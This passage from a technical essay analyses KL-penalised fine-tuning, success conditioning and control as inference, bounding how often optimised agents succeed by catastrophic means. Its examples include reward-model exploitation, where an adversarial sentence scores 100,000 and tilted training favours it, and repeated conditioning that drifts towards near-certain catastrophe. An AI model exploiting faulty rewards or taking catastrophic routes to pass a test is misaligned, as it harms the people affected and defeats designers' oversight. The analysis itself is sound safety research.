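| 6 | 58.3% | 4.8 | 0.014 | 0.067 |
| 7 | 57.1% | 4.2 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| 8 | 56.3% | 3.2 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| 9 | 55.6% | 1.8 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| All | | 33.0 | | 2.303 |

More than half the cost comes from position 1, where the base policy is most likely to fail.

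The conditioned walker takes 33 steps on average, although nine would be enough. The base policy's successful runs wander, and conditioning keeps them as they are. A walker that went straight up would also always succeed, but the base policy takes that route only once in 512 runs, so the walker's KL divergence from the base policy would be 6.24 nats.

Bloemendal works through this walk for a general target M and observes that the transition probabilities do not depend on M. A walk conditioned to reach 1,000 therefore behaves exactly like one conditioned to reach 10, until it gets to 10. The total KL divergence does grow with the target. It is 6.91 nats for a target of 1,000, which is 4.6 nats more than for a target of 10, and the extra builds up in tiny amounts over a run that averages about 333,000 steps.

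### Why the steps add up to log(1/q)

The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, so the logarithm of its multiplier is a sum with one term for each step:

log( P(run)/P0(run) ) = Σ log( u(s' | s)/p0(s' | s) ).

Averaging both sides over the controller's runs shows that the KL divergence over whole trajectories equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step, which is the chain rule for KL divergence. Minimising one therefore minimises the other. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* proves the same equivalence for problems that also have state costs.

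For the success-conditioned policy, each term in the sum is log z(s') − log z(s). Adding these terms along a run cancels every intermediate value and leaves log z(end) − log z(start). Every run starts where z is q and ends in success, where z is 1, so the total is log(1/q).

This total is the same on every run, regardless of the run's length. Under Todorov's control cost, a step up from x adds ln((x + 1)/x) to the total, and a step down from x subtracts ln(x/(x − 1)). A step up followed by a step back down therefore cancels out, and the total when the walker is at x is ln x, whatever route it took.

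The largest multiplier on any single step is 2, at position 1. Multiplying per-step caps, as Cloete and colleagues do, would therefore bound the multiplier for a whole 33-step run at about 8.6 billion. The actual multiplier for the run is 10 because of the cancellation.

### Adding a cost for time

KL control also allows running costs, which can also be understood as conditioning. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (Kappen, 2005) estimates the cost-to-go by simulating particles that move without control and removing them at a rate proportional to the running cost. In discrete time, a cost of ℓ(s) corresponds to ending the run with probability 1 − exp(−ℓ(s)) whenever it visits s. The desirability z(s) is then the probability that a passive run from s survives and succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) similarly uses a yes-or-no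 variable at each step whose probability depends on the reward.

Suppose we add a penalty of 0.105 per step so that the walker finishes sooner. This is equivalent to a 10% chance of ending the run at each step. The optimal walker now moves up from position 9 with probability 72% instead of 56%, and takes 17.7 steps on average instead of 33. Its divergence from the base policy rises from 2.30 to 2.84 nats.

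The largest multiplier rises much more than the KL divergence, which rises by only about a quarter. Runs no longer share a single multiplier, because shorter runs gain more than longer ones. The direct route from 1 to 10 becomes about 43 times as likely as under the base policy, up from 10 times. If that route were harmful, the designers would have more than quadrupled its probability by asking for speed.

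### Steering in continuous time

Kappen's paper concerns systems that move continuously, such as a particle pushed from side to side by noise. The controller adds a push u and incurs a cost proportional to u². The equation for the optimal cost is normally nonlinear and hard to solve in many dimensions, but taking the exponential of the negative cost makes it linear. In the companion paper, *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, Kappen traces this transformation to Schrödinger's work in quantum mechanics and credits its first use in control theory to earlier researchers. Neither paper's derivation starts from KL divergence. Todorov made the connection by showing that, over a short time, the squared push is proportional to the KL divergence between the controlled and passive motion.

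In one of Kappen's examples, a particle must pass through one of two slits in a barrier. Hitting the barrier has infinite cost, just as failure does in the random walk. Most uncontrolled particles hit the barrier, so even with 100,000 simulated trajectories, the estimated cost was sometimes off by about 6. Kappen also simulated particles that were already steered toward the slits, and reweighted them to correct for the steering. With only 100 of these trajectories for each starting position, the largest error was around 0.1.

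A second example has two very narrow slits at positions 1 and −1. If the particle is at x, the noise has strength ν and the time left is T, the best push is

u = ( tanh(x/(νT)) − x ) / T.

The term tanh(x/(νT)) is the average position of the slit the particle would pass through on successful passive runs. With ν = 1 and x = 0.5, this average is 0.24 when two units of time remain, so the controller pushes the particle towards the middle. When half a unit remains, the average is 0.76, so the controller pushes it towards the nearer slit. Without noise, the controller would choose a slit at once, but Kappen explains that committing early would waste effort when noise may still carry the particle to either slit.

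### Control as inference

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2012), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, skip the Bellman equation and write the entire cost as one KL divergence over trajectories. With a total state cost of R(x) on trajectory x, the controller minimises

D(P‖P0) + average of R under P.

The minimiser is P0(x) exp(−R(x))/Z, where Z is the sum of P0(x) exp(−R(x)) over all trajectories, and the objective's minimum value is −log Z. If R is zero for success and infinite for failure, Z is q and the minimiser is the success-conditioned distribution.

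Finding each step's probabilities is then an inference problem, which means calculating the probabilities of some variables given the values of others. Kappen and colleagues represent the problem as a graphical model, a network that records which variables directly affect each other. Standard algorithms for such networks pass messages backwards from the goal, and these messages play the same role as z.

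Kappen and colleagues test this on a puzzle with a ring of four locations and a tower of four blocks. The controller has eight time steps to move the tower from location 1 to location 3. Under the passive dynamics, the controller picks a location at random and moves a block left, right or not at all. Kappen and colleagues fix the first and last arrangements and infer the moves in between. There is no state cost, so this is conditioning on success. The first block is equally likely to go left or right, since both directions lead to the goal equally often. The plan they extract spreads the blocks out until each location has one, then rebuilds the tower.

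To extract a plan, however, they take the most probable move at each step instead of sampling one. This still reaches the goal, but it no longer follows the conditioned distribution. In the random walk, moving up is always the more probable move or the only one, so this walker would go straight to 10, and its largest multiplier would be 512 instead of 10. An agent that relies on the bound on catastrophe therefore has to sample its actions, even when one action looks best.

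The calculations also grow quickly. Exact inference for four blocks on six locations within 11 steps needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, an approximate method, failed to converge on larger rings. The cluster variation method, also approximate, found a correct plan in every case tested but took more computing time.

### Conditions on averages

Physicists often condition a random process on its average behaviour over a long time, such as the rate at which it exchanges heat. In *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes*, Chetrite and Touchette (2015) start from a Markov process and look for the Markov process closest to it in KL divergence that makes a rare average typical. They call the result the driven process. It also solves a control problem with a quadratic penalty on steering. In the limit of long runs, it has the same typical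 behaviour as the original process conditioned on the rare average.

This equivalence is weaker than the one for the random walk. Consider a fair coin conditioned on landing heads exactly 75 times in 100 flips. The chance of heads on the next flip is the number of heads still needed divided by the number of flips left, so it depends on the count so far. If the first ten flips were all heads, the chance on the eleventh would be 65/90, or 72%. The driven process is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. It diverges from the fair coin by 13.1 nats over 100 flips, compared with 15.5 nats for the conditioned coin, but lands heads exactly 75 times in only 9% of runs.

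As the number of flips grows, the difference in KL divergence per flip tends to zero. But designers who need every run to meet a condition can't substitute a policy that meets it only on average. They can include the count in the state, which makes the h-transform exact again.

Chetrite and Touchette also require a convex rate function. The rate function describes how quickly each average becomes improbable as the run gets longer. Without convexity, there may be no driven process that matches the conditioned one.

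### Control over every transition

KL control assumes that the controller can change the probabilities of every transition. Todorov considers this assumption more restrictive than measuring the cost by KL divergence, because the controls must be able to cause the same transitions as the noise. In Kappen's continuous version, noise and control must act in the same dimensions, so the controller can't push in a direction that has no noise. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that many control problems fall outside the class that KL control covers.

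A language model writing a text does have this power, because the probability of each token is also the probability of the transition to the text with that token appended. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same simplification by letting each action correspond to one next state. If the text so far is s, the success-conditioned model writes token a with probability

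π0(a | s) × z(s followed by a) / z(s),

where z is the base model's chance of completing a text successfully. A model that could calculate these chances exactly would succeed every time without discarding a draft.

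## Reward penalties and reinforcement learning as inference

Developers can't calculate a language model's exact chance of success after every token, so they train the model to succeed more often. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many training methods also subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. They then maximise

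J(P) = average of r under P − β × D(P‖P0),

where r(x) is the reward for trajectory x and β sets the weight of the penalty. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the policy that maximises J is the mixture that meets a success target p with the smallest KL divergence. The choice of β determines p.

### The optimum is an exponential tilt

The exponential tilt of the base distribution is

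Pβ(x) = P0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of P0(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all trajectories. Taking the logarithm of P(x)/Pβ(x) and averaging under P gives

D(P‖Pβ) = D(P‖P0) − (average of r under P)/β + log Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging,

J(P) = β log Z − β D(P‖Pβ).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when P is the tilt, so the tilt is the unique best policy. KL control has the same solution, with the reward divided by β in place of a negative cost.

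The identity also applies when a neural network can't represent the tilt exactly. The best policy the network can represent is then the one with the smallest D(P‖Pβ).

### How β sets the success target

With a reward of 1 or 0, the tilt multiplies the probability of every success by exp(1/β), leaves every failure alone, and then rescales everything. The proportions within the successes and within the failures don't change. Only the odds of success do:

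p/(1 − p) = exp(1/β) × q/(1 − q).

The assistant's base odds of success are 1 to 49. A target of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the odds must rise by a factor of 441. Since ln 441 is 6.09, β must be 1/6.09, or about 0.164.

| β | Factor on the odds | Success rate | Divergence from base policy (nats) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.3% | 0.02 | 0.018% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13.1% | 0.14 | 0.037% |
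| 0.25 | 55 | 52.7% | 1.38 | 0.13% |
| 0.164 | 441 | 90% | 3.20 | 0.23% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.8% | 3.89 | 0.25% |

At each optimum, a small increase in the success probability p raises the KL divergence by 1/β nats per unit of p. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, so its increase cancels the reward gained.

A developer needs to know the base success rate q to calculate the success rate that a given β produces. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) recommends specifying the target success rate instead, because it is easier to interpret. The choice matters when a developer uses one β for tasks of varying difficulty. At β = 0.164, a task with a base success rate of 50% ends up at 99.8%, while one with a base rate of 0.2% reaches only 47%. Each success on the harder task becomes 235 times as likely, compared with 500 times if the developer guaranteed success. A fixed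 β caps this multiplier, as a quantilizer does, but the cap is loose at exp(1/β), or 441 here, however rare success is.

Developers have also tried adjusting β to keep the divergence near a target. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert says that the first paper to train them on human feedback used a controller that raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. With success-or-failure rewards, this could go wrong on easy tasks. The tilt never diverges from the base policy by more than log(1/q), so a controller with a higher target would keep lowering β towards zero.

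The formula for β describes the exact optimum of J, but real algorithms may optimise something slightly different. The popular algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that under GRPO the success rate converges to a value above the base rate, and that this value depends on the base rate and the weight of the KL penalty. The best policy at each step also depends on the mean and variance of the previous policy's rewards, so Dymetman's statement that GRPO optimises precisely J is too strong. Setting β = 0.164 may not give the assistant a 90% success rate under GRPO.

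### Rewards without an upper limit

The cap of exp(1/β) exists because no reward exceeds 1. In an online debate about fine-tuning, one commenter imagines a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence that the reward model wrongly scores at 100,000. If the base model is equally likely to produce each sentence, conditioning on a reward above 99 produces the adversarial sentence about one time in 10,000.

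The tilt would need a β of about 21,700 to keep the adversarial sentence that rare. That penalty would be so heavy that the average reward of ordinary sentences would rise only from 50 to 50.04, compared with 99.5 under conditioning. Lowering β would soon make the model produce the adversarial sentence almost every time.

Replacing the score with a pass mark removes this problem, because a sentence gains nothing from exceeding the mark. A pass mark doesn't help when the test itself is wrong. Another commenter points out that conditioning on a faulty score has the same faults as KL-penalised training on a pass-or-fail version of that score. This follows from the formula for the tilt.

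### What happens as β goes to zero

As β shrinks, the odds of success grow without limit and the tilt approaches the success-conditioned distribution. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove this for language models with a verifier, a program that marks each answer right or wrong. Dymetman, a co-author of that paper, adds that the divergence from the conditioned distribution to the tilt also tends to zero. The calculation is short. On every success, the tilt's probability is p × P0(x | S), so

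D(P0(· | S)‖Pβ) = log(1/p).

For the assistant, this divergence is 0.105 nats at β = 0.164 and 0.002 nats at β = 0.1. The divergence in the other direction, D(Pβ‖P0(· | S)), is infinite at every positive β because the tilt still fails occasionally. An ordinary language model also gives failures some probability, as it does every output, so Dymetman concludes that developers can't train one by minimising D(P‖P0(· | S)). They can minimise D(P0(· | S)‖P) instead.

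When β is exactly 0, the penalty disappears and the objective is just the success rate. As *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, this objective depends on the total probability of correct outputs but not on how a policy divides it among them. All policies that always succeed are therefore equally good. The next table gives J for some of the assistant's policies.

| Policy | β = 0.164 | β = 0.01 | β = 0 |
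|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base policy | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Mixture with a 90% success rate | 0.375 | 0.868 | 0.900 |
| Success-conditioned | 0.358 | 0.961 | 1 |
| Always careful | 0.310 | 0.958 | 1 |
| Always by catastrophic means | −0.626 | 0.901 | 1 |

For any positive β, the conditioned policy scores higher than every other policy that always succeeds. The gap is β times the difference in their divergences from the base policy, so it shrinks in proportion to β and vanishes at β = 0. An objective with a very small positive β therefore has different optima from one with β = 0, even though the two objectives are almost the same.

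A small β also changes which imperfect policies score best. When β is below about 0.015, a policy that always succeeds by catastrophic means scores higher than the 90% mixture. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs. Three are valid, and the base model gives them probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. One candidate policy is valid 93% of the time and keeps those proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but produces a single output in 88% of runs. By Dymetman's formula, the second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. If training can't reach the exact optimum, lowering β may therefore move the policy further from the conditioned distribution.

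### Treating success as something observed

Reinforcement learning as inference is another way to derive the tilt. In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) describe it as assuming that the agent will succeed and asking which actions it most likely took, instead of asking which actions would maximise future reward. They trace the idea back at least two decades.

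The method adds an optimality variable, O, which equals 1 when a run counts as optimal. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026), a paper on robot learning, gives reaching a goal and satisfying the task's constraints as examples of what O = 1 can mean. The base policy supplies the prior distribution over trajectories. The researcher treats O = 1 as observed and applies Bayes' rule:

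P(x | O = 1) = P0(x) × P(O = 1 | x) / P(O = 1).

If O = 1 exactly when the run succeeds, this posterior is the success-conditioned distribution. It is the tilt if P(O = 1 | x) is 1 for a success and exp(−1/β) for a failure. These values come from subtracting 1 from every reward, which doesn't change the best policy. A positive β therefore corresponds to a success signal with a false-positive rate of exp(−1/β).

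At β = 0.164, the signal wrongly marks one failure in 441 as a success. In 100,000 runs of the assistant's base policy, it marks all 2,000 successes and about 222 of the 98,000 failures as successes. True successes make up 90% of the marked runs, which is the target that this β produces. As β goes to zero, the false positive rate also goes to zero.

### The evidence lower bound

The probability P(O = 1) is called the evidence. Its logarithm is often hard to calculate, but any policy P gives a lower bound on it. Write L(x) for P(O = 1 | x). Then

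log P(O = 1) = log Σ P(x) × [ P0(x) L(x) / P(x) ]
 ≥ Σ P(x) × log[ P0(x) L(x) / P(x) ]
 = average of log L under P − D(P‖P0).

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The last line is the evidence lower bound, which falls short of the true value by D(P‖P(· | O = 1)), so maximising the bound gives the posterior. With the unreliable signal, log L is (r − 1)/β and the bound equals (J(P) − 1)/β, so maximising it also maximises the KL-penalised reward J(P).

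When success is a hard requirement, log L is zero on successes and minus infinity on failures. Any policy that sometimes fails has a bound of minus infinity. A policy that always succeeds has a bound of −D(P‖P0), which is at most log q. The maximum bound is therefore the negative of the smallest divergence that guarantees success, or −3.91 for the assistant.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) applies the bound to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The same reasoning may not always lead to a correct answer, so the posterior weights each piece of reasoning by its chance of doing so. A second model, which sees a hint about the answer, learns to propose reasoning that is likely to lead to a correct answer. The bound equals the log-probability of a correct answer minus the divergence of the second model's proposals from the posterior.

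The inference view has limits when the agent acts in an uncertain world. In a random environment, exact inference conditions on success by changing the probabilities of the environment's outcomes as well as the agent's choices, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes can produce risk-seeking policies. An agent that doesn't yet know its environment must also consider what it could learn from its actions. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that the popular approximation can perform poorly on very basic problems because it neglects this, and that a small modification fixes it. Neither problem arises for a language model that only writes a text and has a known test to pass.

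### When the prior moves

Training can change two inputs to the bound, the policy P and the prior. Abdolmaleki and colleagues alternate between updating the two. Their algorithm first improves P while holding the current policy fixed as the prior, then trains the current policy to imitate P. The trained policy becomes the prior for the next round.

In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) similarly replace the reference policy with the latest model at the start of each round. With a success-or-failure reward, each round solved exactly multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), so k rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by k. At β = 1, six rounds would raise the assistant's success rate from 2% to 89%. The relative probabilities of its successes would not change, so the policy would still approach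 the success-conditioned policy.

That result depends on solving every round exactly. If an error in one round shifts the assistant from careful to hurried plans, the next round's penalty is measured from the new proportions and doesn't push them back towards the old ones. A penalty measured from a fixed base policy would continue to discourage the shift. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty controls each update but lets the model drift away from where it began. In seven comparisons using small models trained partly on outputs from earlier policies, their method was more accurate than GRPO on mathematics problems. This is good evidence that the method learns well, but it doesn't show that the final model stays close to the original.

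### Principle or stopgap

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied the inference view to fine-tuning language models. They argued that maximising reward alone is the wrong objective because it causes distribution collapse, in which the model produces only a few outputs. Adding a KL penalty makes the target a Bayesian posterior, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. They concluded that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for this task, and that developers should instead define a target distribution and then approximate it.

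The mathematics is right, but the argument from collapse is weaker for success-or-failure rewards. Maximising a graded reward with a single best output requires the model to produce only that output. A success-or-failure reward allows collapse but does not require it, because a varied policy that always succeeds scores just as well. The Bayesian description is also most literal when success is a hard requirement, since with a positive β the developer chooses the strength of the "evidence".

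An online summary of the paper started a dispute about whether staying close to the original model is valuable in itself. One commenter considered it more of a hack than a principle, and thought a model should usually settle on the output that looks best. Developers who want variety, the commenter argued, should reward it directly, for example by asking for a solution that works given that all previous attempts failed, so that near-copies of those attempts score badly. The commenter valued the KL penalty mainly for helping training, since it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Another commenter compared the problem to finding the shortest path through a maze, where spreading probability over several good paths is worse than taking the best one.

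Others defended the penalty by arguing that the reward may never be good enough. For example, developers may never learn to score truthfulness reliably, and staying near existing text limits how far a model can exploit a bad score. Human writing already contains much knowledge and many human values, so a reward model that only has to adjust what a language model learned from it has less to get right than one that must define good behaviour from scratch. One defender thought the disagreement was partly about what a language model is for. Closeness to human text may be valuable in itself for a model that answers questions, but only a means to an end for one that makes decisions.

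The dispute depends largely on how complete the reward can be. If it covered everything designers cared about, all policies with the maximum reward would be equally acceptable, and the tie at β = 0 would do no harm. This is true of the maze, where only path length matters. The assistant's success test is incomplete because it accepts catastrophic successes as well as careful ones. Rewarding variety would not fix that, since there may be many different catastrophic ways to succeed. The penalty is therefore a temporary remedy for flaws that designers will eventually learn to correct in the reward, but they have a lasting reason to keep it for harms they can't describe.

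Recent practice has moved away from the penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of the language model GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use no reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for training agents to work at a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version set β to zero. Lambert attributes the trend partly to verifiable rewards being much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. This supports the stopgap view for scoring errors, but gives little reassurance about harmful ways of passing an accurate test.

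## What changes when the environment is random

The results so far apply exactly to a language model writing a text, but not to a robot on a slippery floor or an agent whose task depends on what other people do. These agents can copy the actions in the base policy's successful runs, but they can't reproduce the chance events that helped those runs succeed. So they may still fail, and they can cause catastrophe far more often than the bound c/q allows.

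### Actions and luck

Let V(s) be the probability that the base policy succeeds from state s, and Q(s, a) the probability that it succeeds if it first takes action a there. By Bayes' rule, the success-conditioned policy is

π+(a | s) = π0(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

An action that doubles the chance of success becomes twice as likely. In a deterministic environment, Q(s, a) equals V at the next state, and the formula reduces to the earlier rule for choosing tokens. In a random environment, the environment determines the next state after the agent acts, so the agent does not have the full control over transitions that KL control assumes.

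Russo illustrates the difference with a choice between two slot machines. One succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the base policy picks each equally often, for a success rate of 50%. The better machine accounts for 50.5% of the successes, so π+ picks it 50.5% of the time. This raises the success rate to 50.005%. Always picking the better machine would raise it to 50.5%, so conditioning on success achieves only 1% of the possible improvement.

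The success-conditioned distribution contains only wins. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which the chain rule splits into a part for the agent's choices and a part for the machines' random payouts. The choices account for 0.00005 nats, and the payouts account for the rest.

### When imitating success fails

This problem arises in agents that learn from recorded runs. A popular method trains a model to predict which action preceded a given outcome, then chooses actions by giving the model a good outcome as input. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this fails in a gambling task with three actions, which the recorded policy takes equally often. The safe action always earns a reward of 1. The first gamble earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and the second never earns exactly 1. Among the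 runs that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the first gamble. A model that imitates those runs therefore takes the first gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

Paster and colleagues prove that imitation reliably achieves an outcome only if knowing that outcome in advance wouldn't help predict what the environment does next. Their method, ESPER, sorts runs into groups whose labels don't help with such predictions, then conditions on each group's average reward. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, it raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) similarly separates what a policy controls from what it doesn't before conditioning on an outcome.

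A little randomness can do a lot of damage when success is rare. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound how far an imitator falls short of the return it asks for by

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

Here ε is the largest probability that the environment departs from its usual response to an action, α is the smallest probability, over all starting states, that the recorded policy achieves the requested return, and H is the number of steps. In one of the paper's examples, a good arm succeeds with probability 1 − ε and the other arm with probability ε, but the recorded policy picks the good arm with probability only ε. Each arm therefore produces half of the successes, so the imitator picks the good arm half the time. With ε = 0.01, its success rate is 50%, up from about 2% for the recorded policy,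 while always picking the good arm would give 99%. The shortfall from certain success is 0.5, and the bound gives 0.525.

These failures differ in kind. The imitator in the two-arm example improves a great deal, but less than it could. In the gambling task, the success test doesn't match the goal. If success means a reward of exactly 1, conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 83%, and the average reward is negative only because the test doesn't account for the size of the losses.

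Russo examines this mismatch in a simulated choice among 100 arms. Ninety-nine have rewards that bunch near 0 and 1 and average 0.5, and one reliably gives about 0.9. A faithful test marks each run successful with probability equal to its reward, so raising the success rate is the same as raising the average reward. Counting only rewards above a fairly high threshold as successes improves the average more than the faithful test does, because the reliable arm passes much more often than the others. If the threshold is too high, the volatile arms pass more often than the reliable one, and conditioning on success lowers the average.

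Some methods for training agents on several goals label each run with the goal it happened to reach, then teach the agent to act that way when asked for that goal. When outcomes are random, this can also make the agent less successful. Suppose action L reaches goal A 80% of the time and goal B otherwise, and action R does the reverse. An agent that always takes L when asked for A, and R when asked for B, succeeds 80% of the time. If it receives both requests equally often, L accounts for 80% of the runs that reach A. After training on the relabelled runs, the agent takes L only 80% of the time when asked for A, and its success rate falls to 68%.

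Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain the loss by splitting such training into two steps. The first step averages the policies for all the goals, which can do harm. The second reweights the actions by their chance of reaching the requested goal, which helps. In their example, the two steps together lowered reward by 13%, and they prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy worse every time. With a single goal there is nothing to average, so conditioning never lowers the expected reward.

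Upside-down reinforcement learning repeats this kind of training, with commands that specify a goal and a deadline. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that it need not converge to the best policy when the environment is random. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method gets close to the best policy when the environment is almost deterministic, although some of its long-run results need extra conditions. Around some random environments, however, a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can abruptly change the rate of reaching goals.

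### Guaranteed improvement

For a single success test, Russo proves that π+ succeeds at least as often as the base policy, in any environment. The size of the improvement depends on what Russo calls action-influence. At state s this is

I(s) = (variance of Q(s, a) over the base policy's actions) / V(s)².

The action-influence is zero at a state if the base policy always takes the same action there, or if all its actions are equally likely to succeed. At every state, it equals both the chi-squared divergence of π+ from the base policy and the relative gain in the probability of success from following π+ for one step and the base policy afterwards.

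The policy π+ multiplies the base probability of each action by Q(s, a)/V(s). The chi-squared divergence is the variance of this multiplier under the base policy, which is I(s). Following π+ for one step gives a success probability of Σ π0(a | s) Q(s, a)²/V(s). Subtracting V(s) leaves the variance of Q divided by V(s), and dividing by V(s) again gives the relative improvement, which is also I(s). For Russo's two arms, the divergence, the relative improvement and I(s) are all 0.0001.

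Using π+ at every later step too cannot lower the probability of success, so π+ succeeds from s with probability at least V(s) × (1 + I(s)).

Russo also shows that π+ solves a trust-region problem, which means finding the best policy within a limited distance of the current one. The quantity it maximises is a first-order estimate of the gain in success. This adds up the one-step gains over the states the base policy visits, ignoring the fact that a new policy visits different states. The constraint is

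Σ d+(s) × χ²(π(· | s)‖π0(· | s)) ≤ Σ d+(s) × I(s),

where d+(s) is the average number of visits to s in the base policy's *successful* runs. In most trust-region methods, the designer chooses the limit. Here the data determine it.

The identity lets designers estimate the first-order gain without running the new policy, by measuring how far the policy has moved at states in the successful runs they already have. If it has hardly moved, conditioning has achieved little. Russo concludes that exact success conditioning is conservative. It can't make performance worse or cause "dangerous distribution shift", and when it fails, the failure is visible because the policy barely changes.

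### Repeated conditioning

If one round of conditioning achieves little, designers can repeat it, using each new policy as the base for the next round. Russo left the long-run result of this as an open question. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) prove that for a broad class of problems, the success rate converges to the highest that any policy can reach using only actions the original base policy sometimes takes. Actions with zero base probability never appear, because each round only multiplies an action's existing probability by some number.

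With only one decision, k rounds multiply each action's base probability by the kth power of its success rate and then rescale. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of picking the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. The agent needs 110 rounds to pick that arm 90% of the time and 230 to pick it 99% of the time.

Brun and Sun show that the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best success rate grows at most like log(1/ε) for a single decision. For longer problems in which later rewards count for less, their bound grows like 1/ε^p, where p can be very large. If each step's delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, and the best first action in the worst state is initially worth 0.5 on a scale where no value exceeds 1, their formula gives p ≈ 98. That bound is too loose to predict how many rounds are needed, but it covers the worst case, and they expect that typical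 problems may converge faster.

They suggest that slow convergence can be useful because it avoids drastic changes in behaviour. Each round does avoid them, but the changes add up. Suppose an ordinary action succeeds 90% of the time and a catastrophic action, with a base probability of 0.001, succeeds 95% of the time.

| Rounds of conditioning | Success rate | Risk of catastrophe |
|---:|---:|---:|
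| 0 | 90.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 18% |
| 200 | 94.9% | 98% |

After a single round, the probability of catastrophe is at most c/q, which is 0.11%. After 200 rounds, the agent is close to simply maximising its chance of success, and it accepts near-certain catastrophe to raise that chance by about five percentage points. This can't happen in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, because the first round already guarantees success. The second round has no failures to remove and leaves the policy unchanged.

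### A coin toss that breaks the bound

The bound on catastrophe can fail even in a single round. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether an agent faces good or bad conditions, and the agent sees the result before acting. In good conditions, the base policy always takes an ordinary action, which always succeeds. In bad conditions, the ordinary action always fails, and only a drastic, catastrophic action succeeds. The base policy takes the drastic action in 1 out of every 1,000 bad cases.

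The base success rate is q = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5005, and the base catastrophe rate is c = 0.0005. The whole-run bound c/q is therefore about 0.001.

But in bad conditions every success comes from the drastic action, so π+ takes that action every time. The agent causes a catastrophe in half of all runs, which is 1,000 times the base rate and 500 times the supposed bound.

The theorem is correct, but it describes the success-conditioned distribution, in which conditions are good 99.9% of the time. That distribution avoids catastrophe mainly because the coin lands the right way up, which an agent can't control. Guaranteeing success should also take a KL divergence from the base policy of only log(1/q), or 0.69 nats, but the agent's actual divergence is half of ln 1,000, or 3.45 nats.

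An exact formula shows where the extra risk comes from. Under π+, the multiplier of a successful run is

(1/q) × Π (chance of success just before a random draw) / (chance of success just after it),

with one factor for each draw the environment makes, including the starting state and the final outcome. All the chances are those of the base policy. Good luck makes a factor smaller than 1. Bad luck makes it larger, because the agent then has to rely on whatever rare actions could still rescue the run. In the example, the coin lowers the chance of success from 0.5005 to 0.001, a factor of 500.5. Multiplying by 1/q, which is about 2, gives the multiplier of 1,000.

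When all the luck comes at the start and the agent can see it, there is a simple repair. Within each condition the rest of the run is deterministic, so the original bound applies there. If condition w has base success rate q(w) and base catastrophe rate c(w), then

probability of catastrophe under π+ ≤ average over w of c(w)/q(w).

For the coin, the ratio is 0 in good conditions and 1 in bad ones, which averages to 0.5. The corrected bound can also be lower than the old one. It would be 0.0005, half the whole-run figure, if the same rare catastrophes happened in good conditions instead and a harmless rare action prevented failure in bad ones.

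When random events keep occurring during the run, designers need either the full product or a cap on each step's multiplier, such as the one Cloete and colleagues use.

### The same problem with prompts

A language model has no randomness to contend with once it starts writing, but it doesn't choose its prompts. Suppose 90% of prompts are easy, with a base success rate of 50%, and 10% are hard, with a rate of 0.1%. On both kinds, one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic. Pooling all the prompts gives a success rate of about 45% and a bound of 0.022%. Averaging the bound over prompts gives

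0.9 × 0.0001/0.5 + 0.1 × 0.0001/0.001 = 0.0102,

or about 1%, which is 46 times as high. Almost all of this comes from the hard prompts.

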